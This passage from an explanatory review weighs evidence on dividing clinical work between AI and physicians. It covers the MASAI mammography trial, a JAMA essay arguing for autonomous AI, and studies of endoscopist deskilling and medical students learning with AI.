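To find out whether a better rule could have helped with those two systems, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with that advantage, it gained almost nothing, so any rule based only on the AI's score would have been of little use. A rule that also used the patient's history might have found cases where the radiologists did better, but the experiment didn't include one.

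All of these results come from simulations using old readings. The radiologists had read ordinary mixtures of scans and didn't know that software would later pick out the doubtful ones. A radiologist who receives only doubtful scans might read them more carefully, or might tire sooner. A hospital also has to repeat the calibration whenever the developer updates the classifier.

### Letting AI set the number of radiologists

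MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, tested a more cautious division of work in live care. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each scan for half of the women, while for the other half, commercial software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

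The software therefore allocated radiologists' time, but radiologists still read every scan. The software also marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These include the tumours that screening missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
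| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 1.2 times as high, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline suggests it did.

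Sensitivity did improve significantly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support and had 44% less reading to do. The sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 or so might have been found at a later screening, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial can't show how many belong to each group. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

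The trial also cannot separate the effect of assigning the radiologists from the effect of marking the scans, because the same women got both. But it is a large randomised trial in ordinary screening, so it is much better evidence for dividing the work than any simulation.

### The case for AI alone

MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every scan. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that for much of medicine this kind of safeguard will soon do more harm than good. Their essay appeared in *JAMA* in August. It rejects the position of the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians that AI should only support physicians. The argument runs roughly as follows:

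1. Generative AI already equals or outperforms licensed physicians on five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who use it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
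4. Therefore a physician who supervises the AI on these tasks is likely to make care worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main evidence for the first premise. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's conversational model AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In one trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

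The third premise rests largely on experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues and on Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, this aversion appeared in about three-quarters of studies of it and was strongest among experts. Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians, so MASAI is not a counterexample.

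Three of the four authors have relevant business interests. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary-care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Ezekiel Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and argues that Curai would benefit directly from the regulatory change the essay supports. In a later opinion piece, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses his investment in his son's company, where doctors currently supervise the AI. These interests are a reason to check which studies the essay uses, though they don't make its argument wrong.

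Emanuel and colleagues' selection of evidence does look uneven. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they dismiss a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on Goh and colleagues' trial, which used GPT-4.

The third premise also treats an average as a rule, although results varied widely across the pooled experiments. Instead of removing the clinician from a team that performs poorly, a hospital could let her decide the kinds of case where she does better than the AI, as CoDoC does. In the tuberculosis data, though, no such cases could be found from the scores of the two best systems, and Emanuel and colleagues expect this to become common.

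The harm each error causes matters as well as average accuracy. Suppose that in 100 patients, a supervising doctor wrongly overrules the AI three times, leading to one unnecessary blood test each time, and corrects one AI error that would have killed someone. She has lowered accuracy by two points but left the patients better off overall. She could also raise accuracy and leave patients worse off, if she corrected several minor errors but overruled a correct warning of a heart attack. Studies that score every error equally don't measure these differences in harm.

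### Vignettes, unusual patients and responsibility

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. According to epocrates, models can fail when a real user leaves out information or misunderstands a reply, problems that a prepared case prevents. If a patient doesn't mention that his chest pain started after a long flight, for example, the AI will miss that clue to a lung clot unless it asks about travel.

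An AI that does well on five separate tasks may still not provide good care. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a radiology commentary in favour of AI "teammates", describes a Stanford study that built a diagnostic system by picking the best AI agent for each step. That system was right in 67.7% of cases, while one made of weaker agents that worked together better was right in 77.4%. An error in taking the history affects the list of diagnoses and then the choice of tests, so an AI that handles a whole visit needs to be tested on whole visits.

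In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji raises another objection, about what researchers measure. He notes that in hospital quality improvement, better scores on measurable steps have often failed to bring better health. He cites the second Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which the tool improved the records but had no proven effect on treatment failure. The AI in that trial advised clinicians instead of replacing them, but his general point still holds, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when an AI handles all five tasks without a clinician.

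Newer models would probably score higher alone than GPT-4 or o3 did, which strengthens the first premise. But the evidence that doctors lower the AI's performance also comes from older models. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a chatbot designed for discussion brought doctors close to the AI's own score, so some of the loss in earlier trials may have come from the way doctors and AI worked together.

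A common argument for keeping a doctor involved is that some patients are unusual. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and colleagues note that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some on cases with atypical features. This supports a human check only if someone can recognise an unusual case. A doctor who reads every case might notice one, but a rule that refers cases to a doctor only when the AI is unsure will miss patients about whom the AI is confidently wrong.

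*Beyond autonomy* argues that autonomous AI suits some high-volume, low-risk work, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, but that complex decisions need human judgment and accountability. Not all of its evidence supports this argument. It cites a report that skilled clinicians became much less accurate with AI because they gave up correct judgments when the AI's answer differed. This is a problem with clinicians and AI sharing cases, and Emanuel and colleagues could also cite it.

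The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many wouldn't, but preferences may change, and they don't show which kind of care is more accurate.

Accountability is a more serious obstacle. epocrates notes that American insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability assume a supervising human. Emanuel said in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing a wider role for AI only delays the discussion of how to use it and pay for it. The law could hold a hospital or a developer responsible for an AI's diagnosis. Making a doctor responsible gives an injured patient someone to hold to account, but it protects later patients only if the doctor can catch the AI's mistakes.

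### Whether supervisors keep their skill

Both the law and the AMA's position depend on clinicians remaining good enough to supervise. Inattention could undermine this, because people monitor automated systems poorly when those systems are very reliable, according to an AHRQ brief. So could deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through regular use of automated help. A possible mechanism described in the brief is the generation effect: people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.

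The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 installed software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was then on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was installed and the three months after.

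Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Workload may matter more than these differences. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier endoscopists may have had less time to look. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation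 as a possible explanation.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, though they were too rare for this to be very reassuring. It also seems unlikely that endoscopists would lose a skill they had practiced for 27 years in three months. They may instead have grown used to marks on the screen and searched less actively on days without them. If so, a reminder to search actively might help more than retraining.

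### A later test in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
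|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. This weakens the case that AI causes deskilling but doesn't refute it. For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The trial is a related test rather than an exact replication of the Polish study, because it used different software and counted polyps by estimated size instead of counting adenomas.

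### Learning with AI

Clinicians who are still learning risk never acquiring the skill, but AI can also help teach it. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested AI as both a diagnostic aid and a teaching aid with 336 second-year medical students at a Chinese hospital. After a lecture on lung disease, the students watched a 25-minute lesson on ten real cases, either with or without an AI's annotations. They then judged whether nodules on 30 chest scans were cancerous, and a random half had the AI's help.

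Each correct answer added the student's stated confidence, from 1 to 10, to their score, and each wrong answer subtracted it, so totals could run from −300 to 300. Students with AI only during the test scored about 60 points higher than students with no AI, and those with AI only during the lesson scored about 22 points higher. Students with AI during both scored highest. The share of correct answers followed the same pattern.

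Having AI at only one stage made students miss more cancers, while having it at both made them miss fewer. Among students with AI help in the test, those who had learned with AI rejected 15.5% of its correct answers, compared with 22.8% for the others. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Learning with AI therefore made students accept more good advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice, although the AI seems to have been wrong on only about five scans.

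This doesn't contradict the Polish result. The students started with almost no skill and took the test soon after a short lesson. The experiment therefore shows that AI can help beginners learn, but it doesn't show how years of assisted work affect an expert.

### The price of staying in practice

Which skills clinicians need to keep depends on what the hospital wants them to do. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Better technology later made open surgery unnecessary in many of these cases. The comparison applies better to tasks that a hospital hands over entirely to AI than to supervising AI, because a doctor needs diagnostic skill to notice a wrong diagnosis.

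Regular work without AI might preserve that skill, but it could leave the patients seen without AI worse off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, patients benefit on average once endoscopists use it in more than about 43% of procedures. That threshold would rise to about 74% if exposure to AI had already made the endoscopists in those trials 6 points worse without it, because the true gain over their original performance would then be only 2.1 points.

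Radiologists can practise on archived scans with known diagnoses, which puts no patient at risk and lets the hospital check whether their unaided accuracy is falling. Endoscopists can review recordings in the same way, but reviewing them doesn't test how well they move the endoscope to see behind folds in the bowel.
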